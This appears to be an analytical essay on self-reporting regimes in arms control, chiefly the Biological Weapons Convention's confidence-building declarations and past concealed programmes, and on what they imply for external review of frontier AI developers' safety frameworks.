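# How well self-assessment works in arms control, and what it suggests for AI developers' safety frameworks

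## What a self-assessment regime is and how to judge one

A self-assessment regime is one in which a state, company or person bound by a rule judges or reports its own compliance. Many countries run income tax partly this way. Taxpayers declare what they earned, and the tax office accepts most declarations as they stand. But the tax office also gets figures from employers and banks, and it can demand a taxpayer's records. Arms control and AI safety both have regimes with much weaker checks, and some of these rely on the declaration alone.

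External verification means that a party's claims are checked by someone it does not control, with access to evidence it did not select. Both conditions are necessary. An independent expert who sees only documents the party chose can confirm only that those documents are in order. An employee with full access might find everything, but still answers to the party being checked.

A checker counts as external only if it is outside the body that the rules bind. Suppose a lawyer in a defence ministry rules on a missile that another branch of the ministry wants to buy. The lawyer may be independent of the buyers, but the review is still self-assessment, because the treaty binds the state and they all work for it. A review of an AI company by its own audit team is also self-assessment, and Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*,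 expect outsiders to question its reliability for that reason.

### Arrangements in between

In peer review, parties bound by the same rule examine one another. Members of the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), the treaty that bans germ weapons, have tried this several times since 2013, as Filippa Lentzos recounts in *Compliance & Enforcement in the Biological Weapons Regime* (2019), a study for the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR. In a related exercise in 2016, the German defence ministry opened its military microbiology institute in Munich to 20 international experts. They reported that they had gained good insight into the institute's work and were reassured that all of it served permitted purposes. Outside visitors are harder to pressure than staff, but Germany chose which site they saw. UNIDIR considers such exercises useful for building some confidence but limited as verification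 tools.

An audit paid for by the audited party can go much deeper than a visit, but the auditor has a worse incentive. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) see a significant risk of "rubber stamping" when auditors compete for contracts from the companies they judge, citing financial auditing before the 2008 crisis. Outside testers of AI models can feel a similar pressure even when they aren't paid, because the developer decides whether they get access to the next model. Brundage and colleagues propose grading audits by how much the auditor has to take on trust, from relying heavily on what the company supplies to being able to rule out serious deliberate deception.

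Inspectors from a public body are not paid by the party they inspect, and they may have a legal power of entry. How external the inspection is then depends on where they may go. When BWC members tried to negotiate an inspection system in the 1990s, its supporters wanted both routine visits to the sites each state had declared and short-notice investigations at any facility that another member suspected. Inspectors confined to routine visits could check the declared sites but would have little chance of finding a laboratory that the state had not declared.

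These arrangements can't be neatly ranked, because a paid auditor with free access to a company's records may well learn more than a government inspector on a guided tour.

### Three regimes

The BWC has been in force since 1975. Its members, now 189 states, undertake never to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire biological weapons, according to the Biological Weapons Convention Implementation Support Unit's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological ...* (2025). The treaty has no inspectors because compliance is hard to verify. Microbes reproduce, so nobody can keep accounts of them as one might of chemicals, and the same equipment and skills serve peaceful work and weapons work. Britain, which wrote the early drafts, said in 1968 that verification in the usual sense was impossible. The treaty obliges members to consult one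 another about problems and lets them complain to the UN Security Council, where any permanent member can veto an investigation. The annual forms came later, as UNIDIR explains, after a suspicious anthrax outbreak in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk in 1979 and American allegations of toxin use in Afghanistan and South-East Asia revived calls for real verification. In 1986 members settled on the forms, called confidence-building measures (CBMs), as an interim compromise. Each state should report by 15 April on the previous calendar year, according to *Confidence Building Measures*, a page by the UN's disarmament office, UNODA. The forms cover relevant laboratories, biodefence work, disease outbreaks, laws, past weapons programmes and vaccine plants. Talks on an inspection system collapsed in 2001, when the United States rejected the draft, and the CBMs are still in place. The Implementation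 Support Unit, a UN office of four people, collects and distributes the forms but has no mandate to analyse them.

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 supplement to the Geneva Conventions, requires a state that studies, develops, buys or adopts a new weapon to determine for itself whether international law would prohibit the weapon's use in some or all circumstances. *A Guide to the Legal Review of New Weapons, Means and Methods* (2006), published by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), extends this duty to weapons bought off the shelf and to old weapons that a state modifies. Reviewers consider the weapon's normal or expected use and need not foresee every possible abuse. The article does not specify who should carry out the review or how, and it does not require the state to publish the result. The ICRC's commentary interprets the article as requiring states to set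 up internal procedures and holds that other parties to the protocol can ask to be informed about them, though in 2006 the ICRC knew of only a limited number of states that had any.

The newest of the three regimes belongs to frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. A safety framework is such a company's published policy on which model capabilities it treats as dangerous, how it tests for them and what it does when it finds them. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the central device as an "if-then commitment", under which a developer must apply stronger safeguards or stop if a model reaches a stated level of ability, called the capability threshold. Most frameworks deal with catastrophic risks, such as help with biological or chemical weapons and large cyberattacks. They began as voluntary documents,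 but laws in the European Union and California increasingly require them. Each developer writes the framework it judges itself against, which is not the case in either arms control regime. BWC members, for example, judge themselves against a text that they negotiated with each other.

An invented example shows how much this leaves to the developer. Suppose that under a company's framework, a model crosses the threshold if people without laboratory training complete a set of virology tasks at least twice as often with its help as with a search engine alone. The company must then withhold the model until it has secured the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and installed filters that block such requests. In the company's test, 12 of the 60 volunteers given only a search engine succeed, as do 22 of the 60 given the model. The ratio is about 1.8, so the model does not cross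 the threshold and the company has no duty to withhold it. Two more successes in the model group would have crossed the threshold. The company chose the tasks, the volunteers and the time limit, and it decided whether to test the model with its refusals switched off. It also decides what to do about a result this close to the threshold. Even if the company made all of these choices honestly, an outsider who read only the conclusion could not tell.

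The outsider would also find it hard to compare the result with a rival's. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) points out that different companies' thresholds are often impossible to compare or audit. A company can therefore justify its preferred release schedule while claiming to honour commitments much like its competitors'.

### Five questions

Anyone judging a regime of this kind can put the same five questions to it.

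1. How many parties take part? The participation rate is the share of bound parties that file the report, or carry out the review, at all.
2. How complete and accurate are the reports? The harder half of this is omission: a relevant fact missing from a self-report, whether by intent, error or a narrow reading of the question. A false statement at least gives a checker something to check. Brundage and colleagues use the term "completeness problem" for the task of confirming that nothing material is missing.
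3. Who examines them? A report can be public and still have no reader with the time and expertise to test it.
4. What follows from a bad or missing report? The answer could be a penalty, a delayed product, an awkward question at a meeting, or nothing.
5. Does behaviour change? This is the point of the exercise, and it needs a comparison, because the parties that report most carefully may be the ones that would have behaved well anyway.

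Participation is the easiest of these to measure. Measuring it for the BWC requires only a list of members and a list of returned forms, and no knowledge of what goes on in anyone's laboratories. Discussions of the treaty probably rely on it so heavily for that reason, but it is a poor guide to the others.

Full participation is compatible with exactly the violation that the forms are meant to expose. A state with a secret weapons programme has, if anything, more reason to file than an honest one, because everyone can see a missing form but nobody can see that a submitted form leaves the programme out. Failure to file is also weak evidence of a violation, since a small country with no high-containment laboratory and one overworked official may file nothing and be hiding nothing. A drive for higher participation can even make the forms less informative, because the quickest way to get more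 of them back is to make them easier to fill in.

People who work on the BWC have recognized this for some time. Ralf Trapp, writing for the BioWeapons Prevention Project (2011), noted that returns had grown from 30 in 1987 to 71 in 2010, then asked how much confidence, if any, they had created. *BWC confidence-building measures* (Shearer, Potter and colleagues, 2025) lists low participation as one problem alongside doubts about completeness and accuracy, too little analysis, and restricted access to many of the submissions, and fixing any one of these would leave the others in place.

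The remaining questions affect one another. Nobody can establish accuracy without an examiner, so a regime that no one checks will have no detected errors, even if its assessments are wrong. Consequences can discourage candour, because sensible parties will leave out a problem if admitting it brings a penalty and omitting it does not. Brundage and colleagues discuss a partial remedy from other industries, a "safe harbour", which can reduce the penalty for an organisation that finds a violation through a systematic audit, discloses it promptly and corrects it. Even participation is hard to establish for Article 36, because a state can carry out a review without telling anyone.

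None of the five questions covers whether the rule itself is any good. Homewood and colleagues separate a compliance review, which assesses whether a company did what its own safety framework says, from an adequacy review, which assesses whether the framework and the way the company applies it are enough to control the risk. The distinction matters a great deal when the party being judged also wrote the rule, because a developer can comply perfectly by promising very little. It matters less for the BWC, since the ban on biological weapons is total.

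### Two uses of a self-report

A self-report can inform outsiders, and it can make an organisation examine itself. The clearest official statement of this comes from human rights law, where states have long had to report on their own conduct. In *General Comment 1, Reporting by States parties* (1989), the UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights says that reporting is mainly meant to help each state meet its own obligations, and that it also gives the monitoring bodies something to work from. The committee lists seven objectives, several of which would have value even if nobody abroad read the report. Writing the report should force a government to review its laws and practices ministry by ministry, find out what is actually happening on its territory (including in the worst-off regions, which national averages hide), and identify what stands in the way of improvement. Other objectives,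 such as public scrutiny of policy and the exchange of information among states, depend on an audience.

The BWC's forms have the same double purpose. European Union training slides for the officials who fill them in, hosted by the disarmament website The Trench (2018), list the benefits to a participating state: awareness of the treaty within government, oversight of relevant biological activity in the country, and better coordination between agencies. For example, a health ministry may learn something from having to ask the army what its laboratories are doing, whatever goes into the form.

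Company leaders, like government leaders, don't see everything that happens inside their own organizations. Homewood and colleagues observe that the people who implement a safety framework know things that almost everyone else, including the board, senior management and most employees, does not. A chief executive could learn from an honest internal assessment that a team had skipped a test, even if the public version left that out.

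So a regime can fail at one use and succeed at the other. Outsiders learn nothing from an Article 36 review that a ministry keeps to itself, yet the review may have stopped an unlawful weapon at the design stage. Conversely, if a diplomat resubmits last year's BWC form with a new date, foreign readers get a list of laboratories that may even be correct, but nobody in the reporting state has examined anything.

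The two uses also call for different evidence. Judging whether reports inform outsiders requires knowing how accurate they are and whether anybody competent reads them, while judging whether they prompt self-examination requires knowing who did the work and whether those people had the authority to change anything. There is some reason to take the second use seriously. *The Proof Is in the Process*, by Creamer and Simmons, cites research linking reports to human rights bodies with better rights practices, and two of the four mechanisms it documents, learning within government and the socialisation of officials, operate largely inside the reporting state. But the second use is also easier to claim, because a government or a company can always say the exercise was valuable internally, and outsiders are rarely in a position to disagree.

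## Biological weapons declarations: who files them and who reads them

In 1986 the members of the BWC agreed to exchange information every year on four subjects, but they had not yet designed the forms. Their stated aim was to "prevent or reduce the occurrence of ambiguities, doubts and suspicions" and to improve cooperation in peaceful biology. In the spring of 1987, experts from 39 states spent two weeks on the details, such as which laboratories to include and when an outbreak of disease counts as unusual. They also set the 15 April deadline that still applies. According to the BWC Implementation Support Unit's *History and operation of the confidence-building measures* (2022), the UN had declared that its regular budget would not cover the exchange, and the members did not explicitly agree to pay for it either.

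The members enlarged the system considerably in 1991, when they added biodefence programmes, legislation, past weapons programmes and vaccine plants. They also added a box for states with "nothing to declare" or "nothing new to declare". Since then they have revised the forms only once, in 2011, when they cut some questions and dropped Form D, on contacts between scientists. Six forms remain, behind a cover sheet called Form 0:

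- Form A covers research centres and laboratories, mainly those with the highest level of containment, and, in a second part, the state's biodefence programmes.
- Form B covers outbreaks of disease, and similar events caused by toxins, that depart from the normal pattern.
- Form C covers what the state does to encourage scientists to publish biological research related to the treaty.
- Form E covers laws, regulations and other measures.
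- Form F covers past research programmes, offensive or defensive.
- Form G covers vaccine plants.

This design suited the Cold War worry that a government might be secretly running a large programme to make battlefield weapons. Shearer and colleagues interviewed 53 experts on the CBMs in 2023 and early 2024, and several said that parts of the forms are now out of date. Scientists can do much high-consequence work in laboratories below the top containment level, and Form A may miss it. Outbreak reports and scientific papers are online long before a state lists them in an annual form. But a country with a large research sector might find it prohibitively hard to list all its lower-level laboratories, and every extra question could lead some states to stop filing. In the briefing *Confidence-Building Measures under the Biological Weapons Convention*, Feakes (2023), the head of the Implementation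 Support Unit (ISU), counted 15 working papers on the CBMs that members had submitted since 2018, none of which has changed a form.

### Whether states have to file

Members have never agreed on whether filing declarations is mandatory. The treaty itself does not mention these confidence-building measures. The 1986 conference decided that states "are to implement" them "on the basis of mutual co-operation", and Shearer and colleagues trace the phrase "politically binding" to the same meeting. The national delegations they interviewed were divided. Some argued that a consensus decision of a review conference has the same standing as the decisions by which members schedule their meetings and collect their annual contributions. Others held that filing is voluntary without a legal mandate.

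Richard Guthrie, who writes daily reports from BWC meetings, records in CBW Events' *Confidence-building and transparency plus taking stock* (2025) that delegates discussed the same issues in August 2025. Some wanted to end the argument by making the reports mandatory. But several of the experts who spoke to Shearer and colleagues would accept a legal duty only as part of a package that included verification, which ties a small reform to the hardest one under discussion. For now, the ISU sends a notice three months before the deadline, and a state that ignores it faces no penalty.

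Feakes of the ISU told members in August 2025 that CBMs are neither declarations nor a substitute for verification, and that they were not designed to assess compliance, according to the United Nations' *The Sixth Session of the Working Group* (2025), an automatic transcript of the meeting. This position is slightly odd for a system meant to reduce suspicion that states are breaking the treaty, but it makes more sense as a warning against reading too much into a form. A state that lists its vaccine plants has told the others where they are, but it has not shown what goes on inside. Russia and Iran made a similar point at the same meeting and added that they wanted a legally binding verification system.

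Members can also report on their own compliance at the review conference, held about every five years, but few seem to do so. Of the treaty's members in the Middle East, only Qatar and Saudi Arabia did so in 2022, according to the Biological Weapons Convention Implementation Support Unit.

No rule sets a minimum content for a CBM report. Some states complete every form, some send only the forms with new information, and some send a general statement with no forms. Feakes also found states still using superseded forms, and cover sheets that did not match the attached forms. The participation figures don't distinguish between these reports, so a state can count as a participant after sending very little.

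### How many states file

For more than three decades, most members filed no report in any given year. Feakes counts 17 reports in 1987, 52 in 1996 and 35 in 2003, when fewer than a quarter of the members took part. The number reached 83 in 2016, a review conference year, then fell. The first year in which more than half of the members filed was 2021, with 94 reports.

Totals for recent years depend on the date of the count, because reports keep arriving. In early December 2023, Feakes put that year's total at 100. Shearer and colleagues later counted 104, excluding duplicates, and CBW Events' *Confidence-building and transparency at WG6* (2025) gives 106. The total for 2024 was a record 113. In 2025 the ISU had received 102 reports by mid-August and 108 by 12 September, and it expected the year's total to exceed that of 2024.

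The treaty had 189 members at the time of the August 2025 briefing.

| | States | Share of members |
|---|---|---|
| Had filed a report in 2025 by mid-August | 102 | 54% |
| Had filed it by the 15 April deadline | 67 | 35% |
| Had filed in every one of the past six years | 63 | 33% |
| Had made the 2025 report public | about 36 | 19% |
| Had never filed in any year | 35 | 19% |

The groups overlap but are not nested, since a state can file every year and be late every time. Still, a third is a fairer estimate of dependable participation than the 54% in the top row. The word "regular" can also make filing sound more consistent than it is. In its paper on the Middle East, the ISU applies it to any state that filed in at least three of the past five years.

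The evidence on whether officials read other states' declarations comes from an informal live poll. In late 2024 the ISU held a workshop in Geneva for national contact points, the officials who prepare the forms. People from roughly 90 member states came, and about 60 people answered the poll. Asked whether they looked at other states' reports, 29% said never, 30% hardly ever, 34% sometimes and 7% (about four people) regularly.

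This is a weak sample, as Feakes acknowledged, and it could mislead in either direction. Officials who travel to Geneva for a workshop on the treaty are probably more interested in it than their colleagues at home. But other people in a government may also read the forms, and an intelligence agency could go through every one without telling the health ministry official who compiles its own country's. The poll shows that the people who know the forms best seldom use them to learn about other countries, but it does not show that 93% of governments ignore the reports.

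Figures from the ISU's online platform suggest much the same. The platform holds more than 2,300 reports going back to 1987, and it recorded about 34,000 page views between its relaunch in March 2024 and August 2025. That is about 15 views per report, including visits where the user opened no report. Its roughly 440 registered users came from 126 member states, and the other 63 had nobody registered to open a restricted report.

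Nine states have filed every year since 1987: Canada, Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway, Russia, Spain, the United Kingdom and the United States. Russia's record began with the Soviet Union, which was running a secret weapons programme when it first filed.

### Why states don't file

States that rarely or never file have given the ISU almost no information about why. Shearer and colleagues also tried to reach these states, but about half of their invitations to delegations went unanswered, and 17 of their 23 interviews with delegations were with regular filers. They suspect that some governments were unwilling to discuss the subject with an American research centre. The explanations below therefore come largely from filers, who described difficulties they remembered having or assumed others had. A state with a worse reason for not filing would probably not have volunteered it.

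Apart from the dispute over whether filing is compulsory, the interviewees' main explanation was that the forms take more work than they seem to be worth. The official in charge has to find out which of the country's laboratories, agencies and companies count as relevant, and then who in each has the answers. In many countries that official has no legal authority to demand anything from another ministry. The same few people often also write other reports, such as those on the Security Council's resolution against the spread of weapons to terrorists or on the international health regulations. Bhutan told the August 2025 meeting that small states lack resources more than political will.

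The Geneva poll fits this account. Of the contact points who answered, 42% had worked on CBMs for only one or two years, and about half said they needed guidance or substantial help. A third spent more than two weeks a year on the task, a lot of time for someone who also handles several other treaties.

Most of the work of filing falls in the first year. After that, officials can update the previous year's report, as several delegations told Shearer and colleagues they do. Filing records support this account. Of the 128 states that first filed in 2020 or earlier, 88 filed in at least half of the following years. Excluding the early adopters, which have filed consistently since the system's first five years, the proportion is still 54 out of 90.

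Interviewees also said that low participation reinforces itself. Officials see that many states don't file, that nobody confirms the accuracy of the forms that do arrive, and that little happens to those forms afterwards, so they conclude that filing their own would make no difference.

### Why few people analyse the reports

No one is assigned to analyze the CBMs. The members gave the ISU six tasks related to them, which amount to collecting and distributing the reports, sending reminders, running the website, publishing participation figures and helping states take part. The unit's four staff would struggle to analyze the reports even if asked.

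According to Shearer and colleagues, even wealthy governments can't give the reports the attention they would need, so they read selectively. A government may read only the reports of its neighbours or of states it suspects, or only the forms on biodefence. This is a sensible way to ration staff time, but it means that an unremarkable country's report may go unread.

Language is another obstacle. States can file in any of the six official UN languages, and the ISU does not translate their reports. One interviewee recalled an estimate that human translation would cost about $1 million a year, nearly half of the treaty's annual budget. The relaunched platform offers machine translation, but Shearer and colleagues note that it works only on public reports because it relies on outside software.

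Most reports are not public. In 2023 only 31 of the 104 were, so universities and campaign groups that might have analysed the rest for free could not read them. A government reading a restricted report needs the filer's express permission to pass the information on, so it can't simply ask an outside specialist about something odd. Some of this secrecy seems to be accidental. Several interviewees thought certain states did not know their reports were restricted, or had chosen the setting years ago and never revisited it. Others pointed out that states routinely publish similar or more sensitive facts elsewhere, for instance in evaluations of their health systems.

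An official who finds a gap in a report has no procedure for asking about it except the treaty's formal consultations, which can look like an accusation. A few delegations told Shearer and colleagues that they raise such questions privately. Many would welcome a friendlier way to ask, and in the Geneva poll 77% saw value in discussing the reports collectively. However, a state that expects questions about its report may put less in it.

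### What raised participation

The number of reports filed has risen every year since 2017. The ISU credits its own outreach, which donor states largely fund, and greater interest among members. Between 2022 and August 2025 it ran 55 training events for 1,888 people from 145 member states, and officials from 22 countries explained how they prepare their own reports. The number of members that had never filed fell from 62 in 2020 to 35, even though new states were joining the treaty. Nine states filed for the first time in 2025, compared with one in 2020, and the number of reports filed on time rose from 39 to 67 over the same period.

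The training plausibly did much of this, since much of the burden lies in the first report. But the ISU trains states that ask for it, and a government that asks for help with a form was probably already inclined to submit it. Nobody has compared these states with similar ones that received no training.

The electronic portal probably explains less. The ISU introduced the first version in 2018 and rebuilt it in 2024, yet only 30 of the 102 reports received by August 2025 came through it. Most states still email a PDF. The portal may be more useful to readers, who can now search the archive and ask to be notified when a report comes in.

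Japan has also promoted a "step-by-step approach", under which a new filer starts with one form and adds the others over several years. Supporters argue that some data are better than none, and the approach addresses the first-year problem. But it also means the number of states filing can rise faster than the amount of information they provide, which is why delegates in August 2025 stressed that full reports must remain the aim.

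All of this depends on voluntary contributions. According to the United Nations transcript, Feakes warned the same meeting that the gains could reverse if the contributions stopped.

States that file say they benefit from doing so. Many delegations told Shearer and colleagues that compiling the report gave them a better picture of their own laboratories and research, introduced them to the people who run these facilities, and alerted them to new laws or gaps in the rules. Poorer countries also valued it as a way to find partners and aid. This testimony comes from states that have chosen to keep filing, and no one has measured whether their laboratories are safer or better supervised as a result. Still, because the forms have so few regular readers abroad, the benefits to the filing states may be most of what the forms currently achieve.

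### Attempts to add checking

The conference that expanded the forms in 1991 also asked government experts whether verification was scientifically and technically feasible. They met four times in 1992 and 1993, and the Ad Hoc Group of Governmental Experts' *Report* (1993) identifies 21 measures that might help. A special conference in 1994 then set up a group to strengthen the treaty, and this group negotiated a legally binding protocol. Shearer and colleagues cite experts who think the poor performance of the early CBMs helped motivate these talks. The negotiators considered including improved CBMs in the protocol, and the ISU suggests this may be why the 1996 review conference did not change the forms.

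In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft, arguing that it would not make cheating easier to detect and would put biodefence and commercial secrets at risk. The talks stopped, which left the CBM forms as the treaty's only formal transparency tool. The review conference that opened that November ended a year later without a final declaration, and so made no decisions on CBMs.

Verification returned to the agenda in earnest only in 2022, when a review conference created the Working Group on the Strengthening of the Convention. The group's seven topics include confidence-building and "compliance and verification". It meets for 15 days a year and decides by consensus. The conference urged it to finish before the end of 2025 if possible, but it did not.

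The draft that members discussed in August 2025 would have given the ISU a standing training programme, set up a regular review of the forms and let the ISU compile "factual information" from the reports. The last change would come closest to having someone read the forms. Switzerland supported it, saying that the ISU's own reports are purely statistical and should also cover content. Iran asked where the information would come from and insisted that open sources be excluded, which would leave the ISU comparing states' forms only with one another.

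Russia proposed a new form on military biological work that states carry out in other countries. Several of the experts whom Shearer and colleagues interviewed considered the proposal politically motivated. One would have liked the information in principle but could not take the proposal seriously because it came from Russia. CBW Events reports that in February 2026 delegates were still divided over whether their text should even list past proposals for changing the CBMs.

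The annual meetings of all members have not helped, because Russia objects to the terms on which observers attend, and the members can't hold a substantive session without agreed rules of procedure. They have not properly discussed the ISU's annual report since 2022, according to CBW Events. The 2025 BWC meeting was planned for three days in December but ended on the first, according to its *Draft report of the 2025 Meeting of States Parties* (2025).

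The working group has made more progress. By the end of its ninth session, in August 2026, members had agreed about 93.5% of the draft formally or informally, according to Guthrie's *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (CBW Events, 2026). They settled the whole section on CBMs on the final afternoon, after the United States and Iran both asked for more time to study a compromise between changing the forms and encouraging other voluntary measures. These agreements are provisional and lapse if the members don't adopt the complete text. Sanctions and export restrictions remained the most divisive subject, and Iran and Russia had raised objections in several recent sessions. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, warned that without a deal "the whole process risks imploding".

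The tenth and last session is due to open in Geneva on 7 December 2026 and run for five days. If it succeeds, its report will go to a review conference in 2027. Even then, inspections would not start soon, because in August the delegates were negotiating what a further working group could discuss about verification and whether any of its proposals could be legally binding.

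## What biological weapons declarations left out

Nobody can tell whether a declaration is complete without a second source of information about the same laboratories, and for most countries the public has none. Hunger and Isla (2006), in *Confidence-building needs transparency*, compiled data from the CBMs that states filed between 1987 and 2005, and found almost no analysis of how comprehensive the forms were. The gaps they could identify were visible in the forms themselves. Spain, for instance, had left out the funding of its biodefence facilities, and Italy had listed vaccine plants without naming the diseases. A laboratory that a state leaves off the list altogether is much harder to notice. Between 1994 and 2003, 22 states declared 57 laboratories with the highest level of containment, and defence ministries wholly or partly funded only five of them. Military biology may really have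 been that limited, or the forms may have omitted some of it, and nobody can tell which from the forms alone.

In a few cases, defectors, a truth commission, journalists or foreign intelligence agencies have supplied the second source. These cases can show how declarations go wrong, but we can't use them to estimate how often, because they come only from treaty members where somebody talked or a rival government was already looking.

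### The Soviet Union and Russia

At the end of 1971, a few months before the Soviet Union signed the treaty, its leaders approved a massive expansion of their germ weapons programme. Leitenberg (2014), in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, counts 40 to 50 research, development and production facilities, plus a test site on an island in the Aral Sea. The ministries of defence, agriculture and health ran some, and Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation, ran others. At least seven or eight plants were kept ready for wartime and could together have started producing thousands of tons of agent within a year of an order. By 1990 the military had tested 13 agents and their delivery systems.

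When the Soviet Union began filing CBMs in 1987, the forms covered laboratories, unusual outbreaks, scientific publications and contacts between scientists, but included no question about weapons. Even today no form covers a current offensive programme, because a state with one would have to admit to violating the Biological Weapons Convention if it answered truthfully.

The United States had formally accused the Soviet Union of violating the treaty in January 1984, before the forms existed. In October 1989, Vladimir Pasechnik defected and provided evidence from inside the programme. A University of Maryland (2013) presentation identifies him as the director of one of Biopreparat's four major institutes. British and American officials debriefed him, and in March 1990 their governments jointly asked Moscow to end the programme. According to Leitenberg, they raised it as many as fifteen times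 between May 1990 and July 1991. Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev repeatedly denied that the programme existed, although Politburo documents show that he knew about it. Leitenberg adds that Soviet military officials habitually lied to Gorbachev and the Politburo. Even an honest official compiling the CBM would have depended on what those officers chose to pass on.

Boris Yeltsin, Gorbachev's successor, admitted the programme's existence in 1992 under American pressure. Later that year Russia's deputy foreign minister, Grigory Berdennikov, said that banned activities had gone on "from 1946 until March 1992", according to *Russia broke germ weapons ban*, an Associated Press report in The Independent. But the first secret decree ordering an offensive programme dates from 1928, 18 years before the start date he gave, according to Zilinskas (2016) in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its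 Legacy in Today's Russia*.

Members had just added Form F, on past programmes, so in 1992 Russia also had to describe the programme in writing. It filed five pages, covering offensive and defensive work together. The BioWeapons Prevention Project's *BioWeapons Report 2004* says that independent experts judged the document incomplete and thought it misrepresented the programme's nature and extent. For years afterwards Russia reported that it had "nothing new to declare". Zilinskas notes that since Vladimir Putin became president, senior officials have called the Soviet programme purely defensive. That contradicts Russia's Form F, which listed an offensive programme that ended in 1992. Russia has not had to file a correction for either the missing detail or the contradiction.

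The Soviet omission was plainly concealment. Later attempts to open up the programme had little to do with the declaration forms. In September 1992, after more defections, Britain and the United States said the programme was still running and got Russia to sign a statement promising access to its defence ministry's biological facilities. Russian negotiators dragged out the talks on arranging this access until the talks ended in 1996. American and European funding to convert the Biopreparat and agriculture ministry sites worked better, because it gave foreigners access to them and assurance that the work there had become civilian. The three main military laboratories were still closed to outsiders when Leitenberg wrote in 2014.

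Russia's five pages look very thin beside the historical record, which is itself incomplete. Most of that record comes from people who worked for Biopreparat, and Zilinskas points out that even Biopreparat's managers lacked the clearance to know about top-level decisions. The officers who ran the military side have spoken about it only to deny that it existed or that it was offensive.

### South Africa

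From 1981 to 1995, South Africa ran Project Coast, a chemical and biological warfare programme aimed largely at the African National Congress and its supporters. The programme later became unusually well documented. The country's Truth and Reconciliation Commission held a public hearing on it in the late 1990s, prosecutors put its former head on trial, and in 2002 UNIDIR co-published a 300-page report showing that the biological work had been offensive as well as defensive. Yet Rappert and Gould (2014), in *Biological Weapons Convention*, found that South Africa had only ever declared a past defensive programme in its CBMs.

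Soviet-style concealment doesn't explain the omission, because the government was not keeping the facts from the public. Some officials Rappert and Gould interviewed did not think the word "offensive" applied to Project Coast. One described it as "efforts to try to find assassination weapons", and another doubted that it had been a state programme rather than the work of individuals. A third recalled a debate within his own government over whether an assassination programme counts. The treaty's text gives this narrow reading little support. It bans weapons designed to use germs or toxins "for hostile purposes or in armed conflict", and poisoning a political opponent at home is surely a hostile purpose. Rappert and Gould ask whether diplomats would have been so quiet if the intended victims had not been South Africans or other Africans.

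Form F makes it easier to answer narrowly. Its title covers past research and development, but the BioWeapons Prevention Project noticed that the details requested concern production, testing, weaponization, stockpiling and destruction. A government whose predecessors never built a stockpile could find little in the form that seemed to apply. Isla and Hunger (2006), in *BWC 2006*, add that the form has no explicit request for information on the organisms a programme worked on or where the work took place.

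South Africa's omission therefore seems to have come from a narrow reading that nobody later bothered to correct, though the evidence on motive is thin. Rappert and Gould say they avoided interview questions that might threaten or embarrass people, including questions about some interviewees' own part in the matter.

Other governments did not correct it either. In documents from BWC meetings between 2007 and 2012, Rappert and Gould found little or no discussion of South Africa's or any other state's declaration of a past offensive programme. Interviewees guessed that somewhere between 1% and 10% of the officials attending had heard of Project Coast. Those who knew about it saw nothing to gain by mentioning it. An official who points out a gap in another country's declaration risks being accused of playing politics, and may invite questions about his own country's. South Africa had also been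 an active and constructive member since the early 1990s, and few people wanted to embarrass it.

Rappert and Gould conclude that something other than its declaration must have been giving other members confidence in South Africa. This undermines the forms more than the omission does, because if South Africa lost no trust over a wrong declaration, it would probably have gained very little from a correct one. Rappert and Gould doubt that further work on the forms will help, and would rather have officials discuss openly what gives them confidence in one another. By 2014 South Africa's declaration had not changed, and the silence around it continued.

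Like South Africa, other well-regarded members filed poor Form Fs. Rappert and Gould reproduce results from a 2006 study by Nicolas Isla, which rated how openly seven states had declared each part of their past programmes, from research and testing to stockpiling and conversion. The states were Canada, France, Iraq, Russia, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Isla found that states that had long and actively supported the treaty were not necessarily open about their past. Isla and Hunger report that such declarations often lacked critical detail and sometimes conflicted with open sources. Many states filed one and never updated it.

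### The United States

On 4 September 2001, the *New York Times* revealed that the United States had been doing secret research that some officials thought tested the limits of the treaty. The researchers had copied the main things that a government or terrorist group would need to do to build germ weapons, according to *U.S. Germ Warfare Research Pushes Treaty Limits* (Miller, Engelberg and Broad, 2001). The Acronym Institute, a British disarmament group, lists three projects. In Project Bacchus, a Pentagon agency built a small germ factory from off-the-shelf parts and used it to make harmless stand-ins for anthrax. In Clear Vision, the CIA built and tested a copy of a Soviet biological bomblet. In the third, the Defense Intelligence Agency planned to engineer a vaccine-resistant strain of anthrax, as Russian scientists had done.

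The BioWeapons Prevention Project says the United States failed to report these activities in its CBMs, along with the production of dried, weaponized anthrax. The anthrax engineering was still a plan when the newspaper described it, so it may not have been due for declaration yet. The factory and the bomblet are harder to excuse, because the forms have required a summary of each state's biodefence programme since 1991. However, the forms limit their detailed questions to facilities that devote "a substantial proportion" of their resources to biodefence, and a lawyer could perhaps argue that a small project inside an intelligence agency falls below that line.

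White House spokesman Ari Fleischer called the projects "fully in accordance with the Biological Weapons Convention", and Pentagon spokeswoman Victoria Clarke said they had gone through legal reviews and congressional briefings. But Form A is for declaring lawful biodefence projects, so their legality would not explain why they were left out. Mary Elizabeth Hoinkes, a former general counsel of the US arms control agency, rejected the legal defence itself, calling the administration's reading of the treaty a "gross misrepresentation" in remarks quoted in the Arms Control Association's *International Reaction to Secret U.S. Bio-Weapons Research Muted*.

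The legal dispute is about purpose. The treaty allows states to hold germs for protective purposes and bans delivery devices designed for hostile use. The United States considers a bomblet defensive if it is built to learn how an enemy's would perform. Hunger and Isla argue that no one can justify work on biological munitions as peaceful. Enemark, in *United States biodefense, international law, and the problem of intent*, asks whether such "threat assessment" projects might make biological attacks more likely.

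Since the projects were secret, leaving them off the forms was almost certainly deliberate. The government believed the work was legal, so its motive for concealing it was very different from the Soviet one. But a foreign official reading the two countries' forms could not have seen the difference, because both left out the military work.

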